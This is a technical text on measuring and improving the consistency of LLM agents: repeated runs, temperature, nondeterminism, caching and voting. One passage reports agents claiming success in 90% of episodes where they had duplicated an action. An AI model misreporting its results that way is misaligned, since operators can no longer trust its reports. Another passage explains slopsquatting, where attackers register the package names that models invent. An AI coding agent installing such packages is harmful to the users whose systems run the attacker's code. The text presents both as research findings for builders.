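Tool-sequence similarity measures how closely the tool sequences of two runs match. It equals 1 − d/n, where d is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, and n is the length of the longer sequence. Turning A into B takes two edits, removing "delete files" and putting it back at the start, so their similarity is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. A and C differ by one insertion, which gives 1 − 1/7 = 0.86. B and C differ by three edits, which gives 1 − 3/7 = 0.57. The average of the three similarities is 0.70.

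By this measure, run A is closer to C, which contains a mistake, than to B, which is just as good a plan as A. Low similarity is a reason to read the logs, but it doesn't prove there was an error. Rabanser and colleagues therefore add a measure that ignores order and compares how often each kind of action occurs, and A and B match perfectly on it.

Argument agreement compares the details of each command. Suppose two runs both restore the "orders" database, one from Monday's backup and the other from Tuesday's. They share one of three distinct settings, so their agreement is 0.33. Their tool sequences are identical, but one run may lose a day's orders.

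### What repeated runs have shown

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) applied these measures to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Each model attempted 19 office tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 logged runs. The ten tools, including a calendar, an inbox and a calculator, were deterministic. The temperature was set to 1, the default for most providers.

Between runs of the same task, tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument agreement 0.69. Part of this gap comes from the method, which compares arguments step by step and counts zero agreement wherever two runs used different tools. Ten runs of a task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 distinct tool sequences, depending on the model. The models' closing messages were almost never identical, even when the tool sequences were, so a test that compares closing messages will raise many false alarms.

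Yagubyan also checked each run for the necessary tools, the key arguments and a suitable final answer, and 77.1% of runs were correct. The share was 90.2% where a model's tool-sequence similarity on a task was at least 0.90, and 61.2% where it was lower. Argument agreement had no detectable relationship with correctness.

Yagubyan concludes that an unstable tool sequence can serve as a warning sign that requires no answer key. That seems reasonable, but the correlation between similarity and correctness was only 0.32. Hard tasks may cause an agent both to vary its actions and to fail, in which case making the actions more uniform would not make them more correct. Even in the stable group, about one run in ten was wrong. Differing arguments also matter on a live system. In this study they were mostly harmless, such as changes in the wording of a search, but in the web shop they include the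 choice of backup.

Vague instructions were a strong source of variation. Four of the tasks were deliberately ambiguous, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". Similarity averaged 0.79 and argument agreement 0.52 on these tasks, compared with 0.89 and 0.72 on the rest. A builder can often make instructions more precise with little effort, before changing any model settings.

When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan suggests comparing only those steps with a reference run. But the tasks typically took only two or three tool calls, which left little room for later divergence, so this shortcut may not suit long plans. The study also used only three or four tasks per category and a single system prompt. Its models date from 2024 and 2025, and its percentages will go out of date sooner than its method.

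Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 newer models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, but with fewer runs per task. They ran each model five times on each of 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 sound airline tasks from *τ-bench*, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. The models became substantially more accurate over that period, but their consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. In a plan like the web shop's, a change of order can be harmless or make the plan fail, so a builder has to check whether the order matters. The study used only one agent design per benchmark, and other designs might behave differently.

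### How many runs are enough

About five runs per task is a reasonable start for estimating an average success rate. Seah and colleagues report that in the cybersecurity part of the joint testing exercise, two open models attempted each task in two sets of hacking puzzles ten times. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. On the easier set of 79 tasks, one model had both successes and failures on 45 tasks and the other on 39, which a single attempt per task would not have shown.

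The levelling off is roughly what we would expect, because random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. Five runs remove 55% of a single run's error, and ten remove only 68%.

Detecting a small improvement takes longer. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the same agent's score on all 500 tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten runs, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much noise, an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement at the usual 5% significance level requires:

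- 2 runs of each version for an improvement of 5 points
- 9 runs for 2 points
- 36 runs for 1 point.

Few builders have 500 tasks, and with 50 similar ones, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points. Detecting a 2-point improvement would take nearly 90 runs of each version, while detecting a 10-point improvement would take four.

If the total number of runs is fixed, it is usually better to test more tasks than to repeat each task more often. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example in which the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs. Running 100 tasks four times each gives an average with a 68% smaller error than running ten tasks 40 times each. Measuring the variation itself requires more runs per task. Their intraclass correlation settled after 8 to 16 runs per task on structured tasks and 32 or more on complex reasoning.

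Rare, disastrous failures take the most runs to detect. If an agent fails with probability q, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. When no run fails, setting this chance to 5% and solving for q gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate, which is about 3/n when n is large. The table gives exact values.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
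|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Five clean runs may be enough for a first estimate of the average, but they don't rule out an agent that destroys the database 45% of the time. A builder needs about 300 clean runs on a copy of the shop to show that the rate is below 1%. The runs should cover the range of incidents the agent will face, because repeating one incident 300 times is little help in predicting how the agent will handle others.

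### Testing each job alone

A failed run does not show whether the proposer, the predictor or the evaluator was at fault. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) tests such skills separately. Its questions are based on formal descriptions of 13 planning domains, so ordinary planning software can work out the correct answers. The seven kinds of question include whether an action is possible in a given state (the proposer's job), what an action changes (the predictor's) and whether a plan reaches its goal (the evaluator's). *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) used a harder version with eight kinds of question and found evidence of two distinct planning abilities, which is a further reason not to rely on one overall score.

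The proposer can be tested on a varied set of states by measuring the share of its proposed actions that the system could carry out. If the rules are known, ordinary code can check this. Otherwise, the actions can be tried on a resettable copy of the system. The test should also measure how often the list of proposals contains at least one action that leads towards the goal, because a proposer that only suggests rebooting the server makes no illegal proposals but doesn't help the agent reach its goal.

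A builder can test the predictor by giving it states and actions from the logs and comparing the next state it predicts with what really happened. According to Li and colleagues, the usual measure is whether each predicted attribute exactly matches the real one. But most facts do not change at any given step. In the web shop, a predictor that always answers "nothing changes" gets five of the six facts right after every useful command, but never the whole state. Kokel and colleagues address this by asking separately about facts that became true, became false, stayed true and stayed false. A builder should likewise report accuracy on changed facts separately.

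Predictions in free text need a looser standard. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) accepts missing or wrong details only if they would not affect the agent's next decision. In *From Word to World* (2025), adding three examples to the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy at predicting states in a simulated science laboratory from 56.8% to 73.1%, so a builder should test the predictor with exactly the prompt that the planner uses. *From Word to World* also compares success in the predicted world with success when the agent takes the same actions in the real environment. If success is much higher in the predicted world, the predictor is making plans look better than they are.

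An evaluator can accept bad plans or reject good ones, and these errors are best counted separately, using plans whose outcomes are known. Overall accuracy can mislead because if only 10% of plans are valid, an evaluator that rejects everything is right 90% of the time. Kokel and colleagues made bad plans from good ones by replacing the last part with other legal actions that miss the goal or by inserting an action that is impossible at that point. Judging plans was the hardest of their multiple-choice tasks. GPT-4o answered 52.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 78.4% overall, and o1-preview answered 63.1%, compared with 87.3% overall. Guessing would have given 25%. Both models date from 2024 and current ones probably do better, but the pattern suggests testing the evaluator first.

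These tests need enough questions to measure accuracy precisely. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* used 130 per job, which gives a measured accuracy of 80% a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

A language model used to score an agent's runs should be checked as carefully as the agent. In the joint testing exercise, both people and judge models decided whether agents had behaved safely. One judge model disagreed with the people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The judge models were usually more lenient. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people marked it as a failure, but some judge models passed it.

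### Searching for inputs that unsettle a planner

All these tests repeat the same input. In use, the same situation can reach an agent with different wording or a missing sensor reading. The easiest way to test the effect of such differences is to rephrase each task. Rabanser and colleagues wrote five paraphrases per task and also made tools fail at random. Most models handled the tool failures well, but many did worse when only the wording changed.

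Adaptive stress testing goes further by searching for the changes that cause the most trouble. Engineers had already used it on aircraft collision-avoidance systems. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025; not the *HEAL* team) applied it to language models driving a simulated car.

The method freezes the traffic at one moment and changes the prompt step by step. Nine changes are possible, allowing 240 different prompts: asking for cautious driving, asking for aggressive driving, removing one of four kinds of sensor data, removing the worked examples, adding noise, and shuffling the order of the details. After each change, the model makes five decisions, such as accelerating or merging left. The method explores the changes with Monte Carlo tree search, which many planners also use, but here each branch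 is a change to the prompt. The search receives a reward if the change made the decisions more varied.

The main tests used three small open models. Llama 3.2 3B gave more than two different decisions out of five on about 60% of the prompts that the search visited, Dolphin 3.0 8B on about 50%, and Qwen3 8B on roughly 20% to 25%. When the search was limited to a quarter of the prompts, the share that were unstable was similar to that in a nearly complete search. Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues take this as a sign of efficiency, but a random quarter of the prompts should give a similar share too. The results support testing combinations of changes more than they support using tree search to choose them.

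A search rewarded for varied decisions also cannot find a prompt on which all five decisions are the same and wrong. To find such prompts, the team used a second version, which rewards the search when the car's decisions lead to worse results. This version found crashes, but it requires a simulator or some other way to score each decision. People also have to write the list of changes, and the team covered only 20 traffic scenes per model.

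A builder with a short list of changes can skip the search and try every combination. For the web shop, five changes would be a good start: shuffle the six facts, reword the goal, remove the examples, hide the disk reading, and supply an outdated reading. The last two can't be combined, which leaves 24 combinations, or 120 calls to the model at five decisions each. The builder then needs to sort the results by type of change, because shuffling the facts should never alter which actions are acceptable, but an agent that can no longer see the disk reading may be right to check the disk first.

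## Lowering the temperature

Temperature is the easiest setting to change after taking a baseline, because it is a single number in each request to the model. A low value makes the outputs more alike and removes some errors, but it makes others persist across runs and gives a search fewer options to compare. Even a temperature of zero does not make an agent fully repeatable.

### How temperature changes a choice

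At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score z. The program that runs the model turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

P(xᵢ) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where T is the temperature, and then draws the next token. Dividing by a small T stretches the gaps between the scores, so the highest-scoring tokens win more often. The formula breaks down at T = 0, where programs simply take the token with the highest score. Engineers call this greedy decoding.

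Suppose the web shop's agent has read the logs and rolled back the update, but the disk is still full. The model gives "restore the database" a score of 2.0, "delete temporary files" 1.5 and "reboot the server" 0. The right action is to delete temporary files, because the backup does not fit on a full disk. For simplicity, we treat each action as a single token.

At T = 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1, which add up to 12.87. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. At T = 0.2, the scores become 10, 7.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.92, 0.08 and 0.00.

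| Temperature | Restore the database (wrong) | Delete temporary files (right) | Reboot the server (useless) | Three samples include the right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 36% | 17% | 74% |
| 1 | 57% | 35% | 8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 27% | 1% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 8% | 0% | 21% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − p)³, where p is the probability of the right action in one sample. A planner that samples its proposer three times gets the right action at least once 72% of the time at T = 1 and 21% at T = 0.2.

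Lowering the temperature makes the model pick its highest-scoring action more often, but doesn't change which action that is. The model picks the higher-scoring of two actions exp(gap / T) times as often as the other, where gap is the difference between their scores and T is the temperature. With a gap of 0.5, it picks "restore" 1.6 times as often as "delete" at T = 1, and 12 times as often at T = 0.2. With a gap of 5, the top action already gets about 99% of the probability at T = 1, so lowering the temperature changes almost nothing. A temperature that suits one model may therefore be wrong for another whose scores are closer together.

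Temperature zero does not guarantee the model's most likely answer, because real actions take several tokens and temperature acts on each token separately. Suppose a model writes "restore the database" 40% of the time, "delete temporary files" 35% and "delete the cache" 25%. The first word is "delete" 60% of the time, so greedy decoding (temperature zero) starts with it and ends with "delete temporary files", although "restore the database" is the most probable complete action.

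### When the top-scoring answer is wrong

Lowering the temperature helps if the model's top-scoring answer is right. If the disk had free space and restoring the database were the correct next step, going from T = 1 to T = 0.2 would raise the share of correct single samples from 57% to 92%. With the disk full, the same change lowers the share from 35% to 8%. A lower temperature also works against the purpose of a search, which is to compare the model's first suggestion with others.

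The clearest benefit is in long outputs, where rare slips add up. If each token had a one in 1,000 chance of being an unlikely choice that ruins the answer, about 3% of 30-token commands would be ruined, but 63% of 1,000-token programs. A lower temperature makes these choices much rarer, just as it nearly eliminates "reboot the server" in the table.

Lowering the temperature can make an agent's outputs more consistent without making them more accurate. In Mehta's 20-question test, lower temperatures mostly reduced variation, but accuracy changed by at most 2 points in the four main models. Agreement between runs is also weaker evidence that an answer is correct at a low temperature, because the setting itself produces some of the agreement.

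### Invented software packages

Agents that write or install software sometimes name packages that don't exist, an error that shows both effects. Packages are bundles of ready-made code that most programs depend on, and a command downloads them from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 language models write 576,000 pieces of code and checked the package names against the registries' lists. Of 2.23 million names, 19.7% were invented. The rate was 5.2% for OpenAI's models and 21.7% for open models.

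They then varied the temperature on four of the models. For the two OpenAI models, the rate rose slightly between 0 and 1, then sharply between 1 and 2, reaching 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.9% for GPT-4. The open models accepted values up to 5, and at that setting they invented more names than they got right. Avoiding temperatures above 1 therefore mattered much more than lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.

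Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. In 39% of cases the name never came back, so it was probably a random slip of the kind that a low temperature removes. In 43% of cases it came back all ten times, and a low temperature can't remove a name that the model writes nearly every time. The team also tried blocking unlikely tokens, but the rate of invented names rose slightly.

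Invented package names that recur are also a security risk. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes how attackers can query popular models at scale, collect the package names the models often invent, and publish harmful code under those names, a practice known as slopsquatting. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package normally gets an error, but once an attacker has registered the name, the same command runs the attacker's code. A low temperature could make this attack easier by making the agent's choice of name more predictable.

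In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes a 2024 trial by the researcher Bar Lanyado, who had noticed that models repeatedly suggested installing "huggingface-cli", although the real package has a slightly different name. Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of these may have come from automated systems or from people who guessed the name, so the figure does not show how many people followed a model's advice.

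Newer models still invent package names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* repeated the study with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. According to a conference summary from OpenSSF (2026), an open-source security foundation, the share of invented names ranged from 4.62% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 6.10% for GPT-5.4-mini. These rates are far lower than those of the open models in the original study, but higher than GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%. *Slopsquatting Is Not Over* (2026), a security company's account of the same work, reports that all five models invented the same 127 names, so switching between them would not have avoided those names. Of the 127, 53 were still unregistered in April.

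The risk also depends on the programming language. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), one small open model invented 12.6% of its package names in Python and 44.8% in Rust, and all eight models tested invented some. A builder whose agent works in a less common language should measure the rate in that language.

### What the experiments found

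Experiments on plans and programs give conflicting advice about temperature, partly because the model did different jobs in them.

In the most thorough comparison, most models that answer without extended reasoning did better at low temperatures. Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, asked models to write a program that simulates a mechanical system, such as a row of swinging balls, from a description. They automatically compared each program and its results with an expert's version. They tested six open models at 12 temperatures from 0 to 1, on 50 kinds of task with 20 random variations of each.

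Two Gemma 4 models hardly changed. The other models did worse as the temperature rose when they did not reason at length first. Ministral-3 dropped the most, from 54% at temperature 0 to 42% at temperature 1. With 1,000 tasks, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4 points. Slips add up in long, exact outputs like these, where one wrong number is enough to spoil a simulation.

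When it reasoned at greater length, the model gpt-oss improved as the temperature rose. Gerstmayr and colleagues describe this as typical of reasoning models, but they give only one example. A plausible explanation is that a model that reasons before answering can correct its mistakes, and some randomness helps it leave an unproductive line of reasoning.

A higher temperature becomes more useful when an agent can try again. *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs* (2025) found almost no difference between temperatures when ChatGPT wrote one program per prompt. When it wrote several, repeats at temperature 0 added few new plausible solutions, while repeats at the other temperatures kept adding more. The study recommends five repeats at a temperature of 1.2 with a top-p of 0, which is hard to interpret because a top-p of 0 should leave only the most likely token at any temperature.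 The finding about repeats does not depend on that combination and matches the last column of the table above.

*RoCo* (2023) tested an early version of GPT-4 on planning collision-free paths for several agents through a small three-dimensional grid. If a plan failed, a program reported what was wrong and the model tried again, up to five attempts in total. A temperature of about 0.6 gave the highest success rate and the most successes on the first attempt, so variety between attempts can't fully explain the benefit of that temperature. But with only 30 runs, a success rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, so the study can't establish that 0.6 is better than 0.4 or 0.8.

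Some tree-search planners are barely sensitive to temperature. In *PlanU*, Deng, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared RAP with their own planner, also called PlanU. Both use Monte Carlo tree search, but PlanU stores a range of possible values for each action instead of one average. Success rates stayed largely stable as the temperature changed, and PlanU beat RAP at every setting.

This result probably does not carry over to a planner whose proposer writes its own suggestions. PlanU adds every available action to the tree and uses the model's probabilities only as starting values, so a low temperature cannot remove an action, and later rounds of search can correct a poor starting value. PlanU also gets the next state from the environment, so temperature has no effect on its predictions. Other design choices matter more here. On six-step block-stacking problems where actions failed at random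 20% of the time, PlanU solved 65% with GPT-4.1 and RAP solved 34%.

### Agents stuck in loops

A low temperature can trap an agent in a loop. In *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents played a video game in which one player sees a bomb and the other has the instructions for defusing it. In early tests at temperatures of 0.3 and below, models got stuck repeating the same unproductive thoughts and actions, though the paper gives no figures. The team chose 0.6 for all five models, in line with advice on avoiding repetition in the weakest of them. Even at 0.6, no pair of agents defused a bomb in real time.

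In the web shop example, such a loop can arise if the agent tries to restore the database on the full disk, gets an error, and chooses its next action from a prompt that has barely changed. If the scores stay the same, the probability that it chooses "restore the database" ten times in a row is 0.4% at T = 1 and 45% at T = 0.2. At T = 0, it will repeat the action until a change in the prompt gives another action the highest score.

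Randomness is an unreliable way to get an agent out of a loop, because it also causes mistakes elsewhere. It is usually better for the program around the model to list the actions that have failed in the current state and block them until the state changes. In Monte Carlo tree search, the exploration term already gives some protection against loops.

A model can also loop within a single reply, writing the same passage over and over. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) examined this in reasoning models on competition mathematics, counting a reply as looping if any sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. A builder can apply the same rule to an agent's logs when comparing temperatures.

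A temperature of 1 does not always prevent these loops. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), eight models wrote very long texts under various rules for choosing tokens, and 95% to 100% of the texts looped at T = 1. Penalizing repeated passages reduced the share to between 27% and 38%, but the texts were no better. At T = 2, 75% of texts still looped under one rule that blocks unlikely tokens. Changing that rule to always keep at least two candidate tokens cut the share to 2% without lowering quality.

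However, the same change made agents perform worse, probably because a story can continue in many ways, while a command often has only one correct next token. Builders should therefore test any method of preventing loops on the agent's own tasks, even if it works well for prose.

### A separate setting for each job

A planner can set a different temperature for each request, so the proposer, predictor and evaluator do not have to share one. None of the experiments above varied the three separately, so the suggestions here are based on how temperature works, and a builder should check them against the baseline.

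The proposer needs variety, so a moderate temperature is usually a better start than zero. A setting called top-p can then remove the least likely options by keeping only the most probable tokens until their probabilities reach a total of p. In the web shop example at T = 1, a top-p of 0.9 keeps "restore" and "delete" and removes "reboot". Three samples then include the right action 76% of the time, compared with 72% without top-p and 21% at T = 0.2. Asking for five different actions in one reply also produces variety, even at temperature zero.

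A low temperature usually suits the predictor because there is usually one right answer. The exception is an action whose result depends on chance. Deng and colleagues give the example of two investments. One always pays 0.9. The other pays 1 with a probability of 60% and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 0.6 on average. RAP samples its predictor several times and keeps the most frequent result, so it treats the risky investment as a certain payment of 1 and chooses it. A single prediction at temperature zero can lead to the same mistake. If restoring a backup sometimes fails, the planner should keep both outcomes in the tree with their estimated probabilities.

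A low temperature removes some noise from an evaluator that gives one verdict per plan. But it defeats the purpose of averaging many judgements, as Koh and colleagues' web agent did with 20 per page, because the judgements become nearly identical. The average also overstates the model's confidence. A model that answers "yes, the goal is reached" 60% of the time at T = 1 will do so 88% of the time at T = 0.2 and always at T = 0. If the provider reports token probabilities, the planner can read the 60% from a single call.

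### Why temperature zero is not repeatable

The same prompt often produces different outputs even at temperature zero, where the program makes no random draws. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

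The differences begin with rounding, which can make a total depend on the order of the additions. Computers store most numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

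A language model adds up many products, in an order that varies. Horace He shows that this is not mainly because a graphics processor's thousands of simultaneous calculations finish in an unpredictable order, as many people assume. When the same processor repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results are identical to the last digit.

A server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size varies with the number of other requests. The server's kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, split up the sums differently for different batch sizes. A customer cannot see how busy the server is, so the order of the additions appears to change at random.

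These differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens have almost equal scores. In the Feynman test, all 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Once two texts differ by a token, each later token is based on different preceding text, so the two can become very different. A long chain of reasoning is therefore more likely to vary than a short command.

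A planner makes so many calls that small risks add up. If 0.8% of its outputs differed between two runs, the same rate as at that token, a search with 140 to 350 calls would have a 68% to 94% chance of at least one difference. The true rate depends on the prompts and the server load. The difference was harmless in the Feynman test, but the same process could make an agent choose a different backup.

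### Making outputs repeatable

People who run a model on their own servers can use batch-invariant kernels, which always add the numbers for a request in the same order, however many other requests are processed with it. With these kernels, all 1,000 of He's texts were identical. The kernels also slowed generation. In a separate test with a smaller model, Thinking Machines generated 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds with the standard software and in 42 seconds with an improved version of the batch-invariant software.

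LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. It also identifies a cache that reuses earlier calculations as another cause of variation. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, notes that special kernels slow down every request, even if only a few need to be repeatable. Processing requests without changing batches would also work, but it severely reduces how many requests a server can handle. The paper instead proposes generating text in the usual fast way and then verifying it.

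Kernels can be repeatable without a low temperature if the program also fixes the seed, the number that starts its random number generator, because it then makes the same draws every time. A builder can replay a failed run exactly, even with the proposer at T = 1.

Repeatability also depends on using the same model and software. Providers update models, so a general name may point to a newer version next month. A builder can avoid this by choosing a name with a fixed version where one exists, such as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11", which Parekh and colleagues used. Batches can still affect a hosted model's output when the version is fixed. On a self-hosted system, keeping the same processor type and software versions also helps, since changing either can change the rounding.

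### Storing answers during a search

A planner can avoid contradicting itself even if the model's outputs vary. The program saves the model's prediction for each combination of state and action and reuses it whenever that combination recurs. This works with any model and reduces the number of calls.

Stored answers matter in a search because the same state can occur many times. In the web shop, emptying a cache or rebooting the server leaves all six facts unchanged, so many paths lead back to the same state. Suppose that 20% of the time, the predictor wrongly predicts that the database can be restored on a full disk, and that the search needs this prediction at five places in the tree. If the planner queries the predictor each time, the tree has a 67% chance of containing at least one false success, and the search will favour the branch that contains it. If the planner queries it once and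 stores the answer, the chance is 20%.

However, a wrong stored answer affects all five places. The search can't detect the mistake by querying the model again, so answers that many branches use deserve extra care. When the agent acts and observes the result, the program should replace any stored prediction that turns out to be false. It should also discard all stored answers when the model or prompt changes.

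The program has to recognize when two states are the same. Comparing the six facts works better than comparing free text, because a model may describe one state in several ways. PlanU treats two descriptions as the same state if a second, smaller model rates their meanings as similar. This matches descriptions that differ only in wording, but it could also merge "the disk is 90% full" with "the disk is 100% full", which need different actions. If actions can fail by chance, the store should hold each possible outcome and its probability instead of a single answer.

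### When the provider controls the temperature

Some hosted models do not let the builder choose the temperature, especially when they reason before answering. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 accepted only the default value, and GPT-5.2 accepted other values only with reasoning switched off. Anthropic did not allow temperature changes when its Claude models used extended thinking. Google allowed changes for Gemini 3 but recommended keeping the default of 1, warning that lower values could cause looping or worsen results on difficult tasks. These rules differ between versions, so a builder should check the documentation for the exact model and mode.

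A model that rejects the temperature setting returns an error, but a service can also ignore the setting without returning one. One way to check is to send a prompt with many acceptable answers, such as a request for any English noun, 50 times at the lowest temperature and 50 times at the highest. If the answers are equally varied in both sets, the setting probably has no effect.

A builder who can't control the temperature can still change how the planner uses the model. The proposer can ask for several different actions in one reply, and the program can block actions that have already failed and reuse stored answers to keep a search consistent. More precise instructions also help, since Yagubyan's office agents varied most on vague requests.

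Many reasoning models also let the builder choose how much they reason, but more reasoning doesn't always improve results. Gerstmayr and colleagues compared five open models with little or no reasoning and with more reasoning. With more reasoning, success rose by 5 to 9 percentage points for three models and fell by about 4 for the two Qwen models, while the amount of generated text grew by a factor of 3.5 to 21. The comparison also changed the temperature, which was zero for the runs without reasoning and usually about 1 for the others, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

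## Running the agent several times: voting, and acting only on agreement

A builder who cannot make a language model's outputs identical can still use the differences between them. The program runs the model, or the whole agent, several times on the same task and compares the results. It can then take a majority vote, which gives an answer for every task, or apply an agreement filter, which acts only if the runs agree. The filter leaves some tasks undone but results in fewer wrong actions.

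### What to repeat

| The program repeats | It compares | Model calls for three repeats in the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| One step | Single actions, predictions or verdicts | 3 instead of 1 |
| A whole plan | Sequences of commands from separate searches | 420 to 1,050 instead of 140 to 350 |
| A whole execution | Final states of the system, or the agent's reports | At least as many as for plans, plus three sets of real commands |

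Generating a step or a plan again only produces more text, but every execution changes the system. Suppose the first run restores the web shop and customers start ordering. If a second run then loads last night's backup, it deletes their orders. The second run also starts from the state the first one left, so it isn't a repeat of the same task.

Even sending one command twice is risky when the agent doesn't know whether the first attempt worked. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) had agents use six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, and made some of their requests time out. When the agent could look up what had happened, leading models told to act exactly once duplicated the action in only 0.5% of episodes. When the first request was still in progress, the lookup showed nothing, and the same models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. Agents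 reported success in 90% of all episodes with a duplicate.

The standard remedy is an idempotency key, a label the service uses to carry out a request at most once. Offering keys on every command that changes something cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. A key makes it safe to resend one request but not to run the agent three times, because each run writes its own requests with its own keys.

Second attempts can also cause other kinds of harm. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents that write blocks of code to operate apps. When a block failed after some of its changes had taken effect, the agent's recovery did lasting harm in an estimated 25% of cases. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something. The rest deleted users' data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

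On a live system, the program can run the planner several times before it acts, compare the plans and carry out one of them. Repeating whole executions makes sense only on copies of the system that the program can reset.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Take a question with two possible answers, such as whether the disk is full, and suppose that each run is right with probability p, independently of the others. A vote of three is right if at least two runs are right, which has the probability

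p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

| One run is right | Vote of 3 | Vote of 5 | Vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 15% |

Voting strengthens whichever answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, more votes make the result worse.

With more than two possible answers, a vote can succeed even when most runs are wrong, as long as the wrong answers differ. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and three wrong ones 20% each, a vote of three is right 45% of the time (breaking ties at random), and a very large vote is almost always right. Bay and Yearick (2026) found this pattern in *When More Sampling Hurts*, where a very small Llama model answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. A single answer was right about 27% of the time, and the vote levelled off at 45% after about 64 answers. Over half of the vote's correct answers were on problems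 that the model got wrong more often than right.

The right answer was among the 256 answers on 88% of the problems. More voting cannot close the gap between 45% and 88%, because a vote converges on the model's most common answer.

Real workloads mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose that 80% of an agent's tasks are easy, with a success probability of 0.95 per run, and 20% are hard, with a success probability of 0.2. Suppose also that each task has only one possible right answer and one possible wrong answer.

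| Policy | Right action | Wrong action | No action | Right when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Vote of three | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% | 81.5% |
| Unlimited vote | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Act only if all three agree | 69% | 10% | 21% | 87% |

A vote of three raises success on the easy tasks from 95% to 99% and halves it on the hard ones, from 20% to 10%. With a vote of five, overall success starts to fall (to 81.1%) because the easy tasks have almost nothing left to gain. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) reported the same rise and fall on real questions and gave the same explanation.

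The filter reaches 87% accuracy, against the vote's 81.5%, by acting less often. Compared with the vote, it takes 12.75 percentage points fewer right actions and 8.25 points fewer wrong ones. If holding back does no harm, the filter is the better choice when a wrong action does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. In the web shop, holding back leaves the shop closed until somebody else repairs it, so wrong actions would have to be more harmful than that to justify the filter.

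### Errors that every run shares

The filter works in that example because runs on the hard tasks sometimes disagree. If the model instead gave the same wrong answer to the hard tasks every time, a single run would be right 76% of the time, and answers on which three runs agree would be right 77% of the time. Requiring ten runs to agree would lower this to 71%, because a slip in any one run discards a right answer, while the wrong answers to the hard tasks always pass.

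Runs can make the same errors without any contact between them. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions with the same model and found that each problem's success rate varied between sessions by little more than chance would produce. The runs were independent draws from the same probabilities, and for some problems those probabilities favoured a wrong answer, so starting a fresh session doesn't help.

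Reasoning before answering seems to make the remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of a Qwen3 model with reasoning mode on and off, keeping the model otherwise unchanged. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers would be the same. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, typically by 13 percentage points. On one set of ten-option questions, it rose from 60% to 75% for the smaller model.

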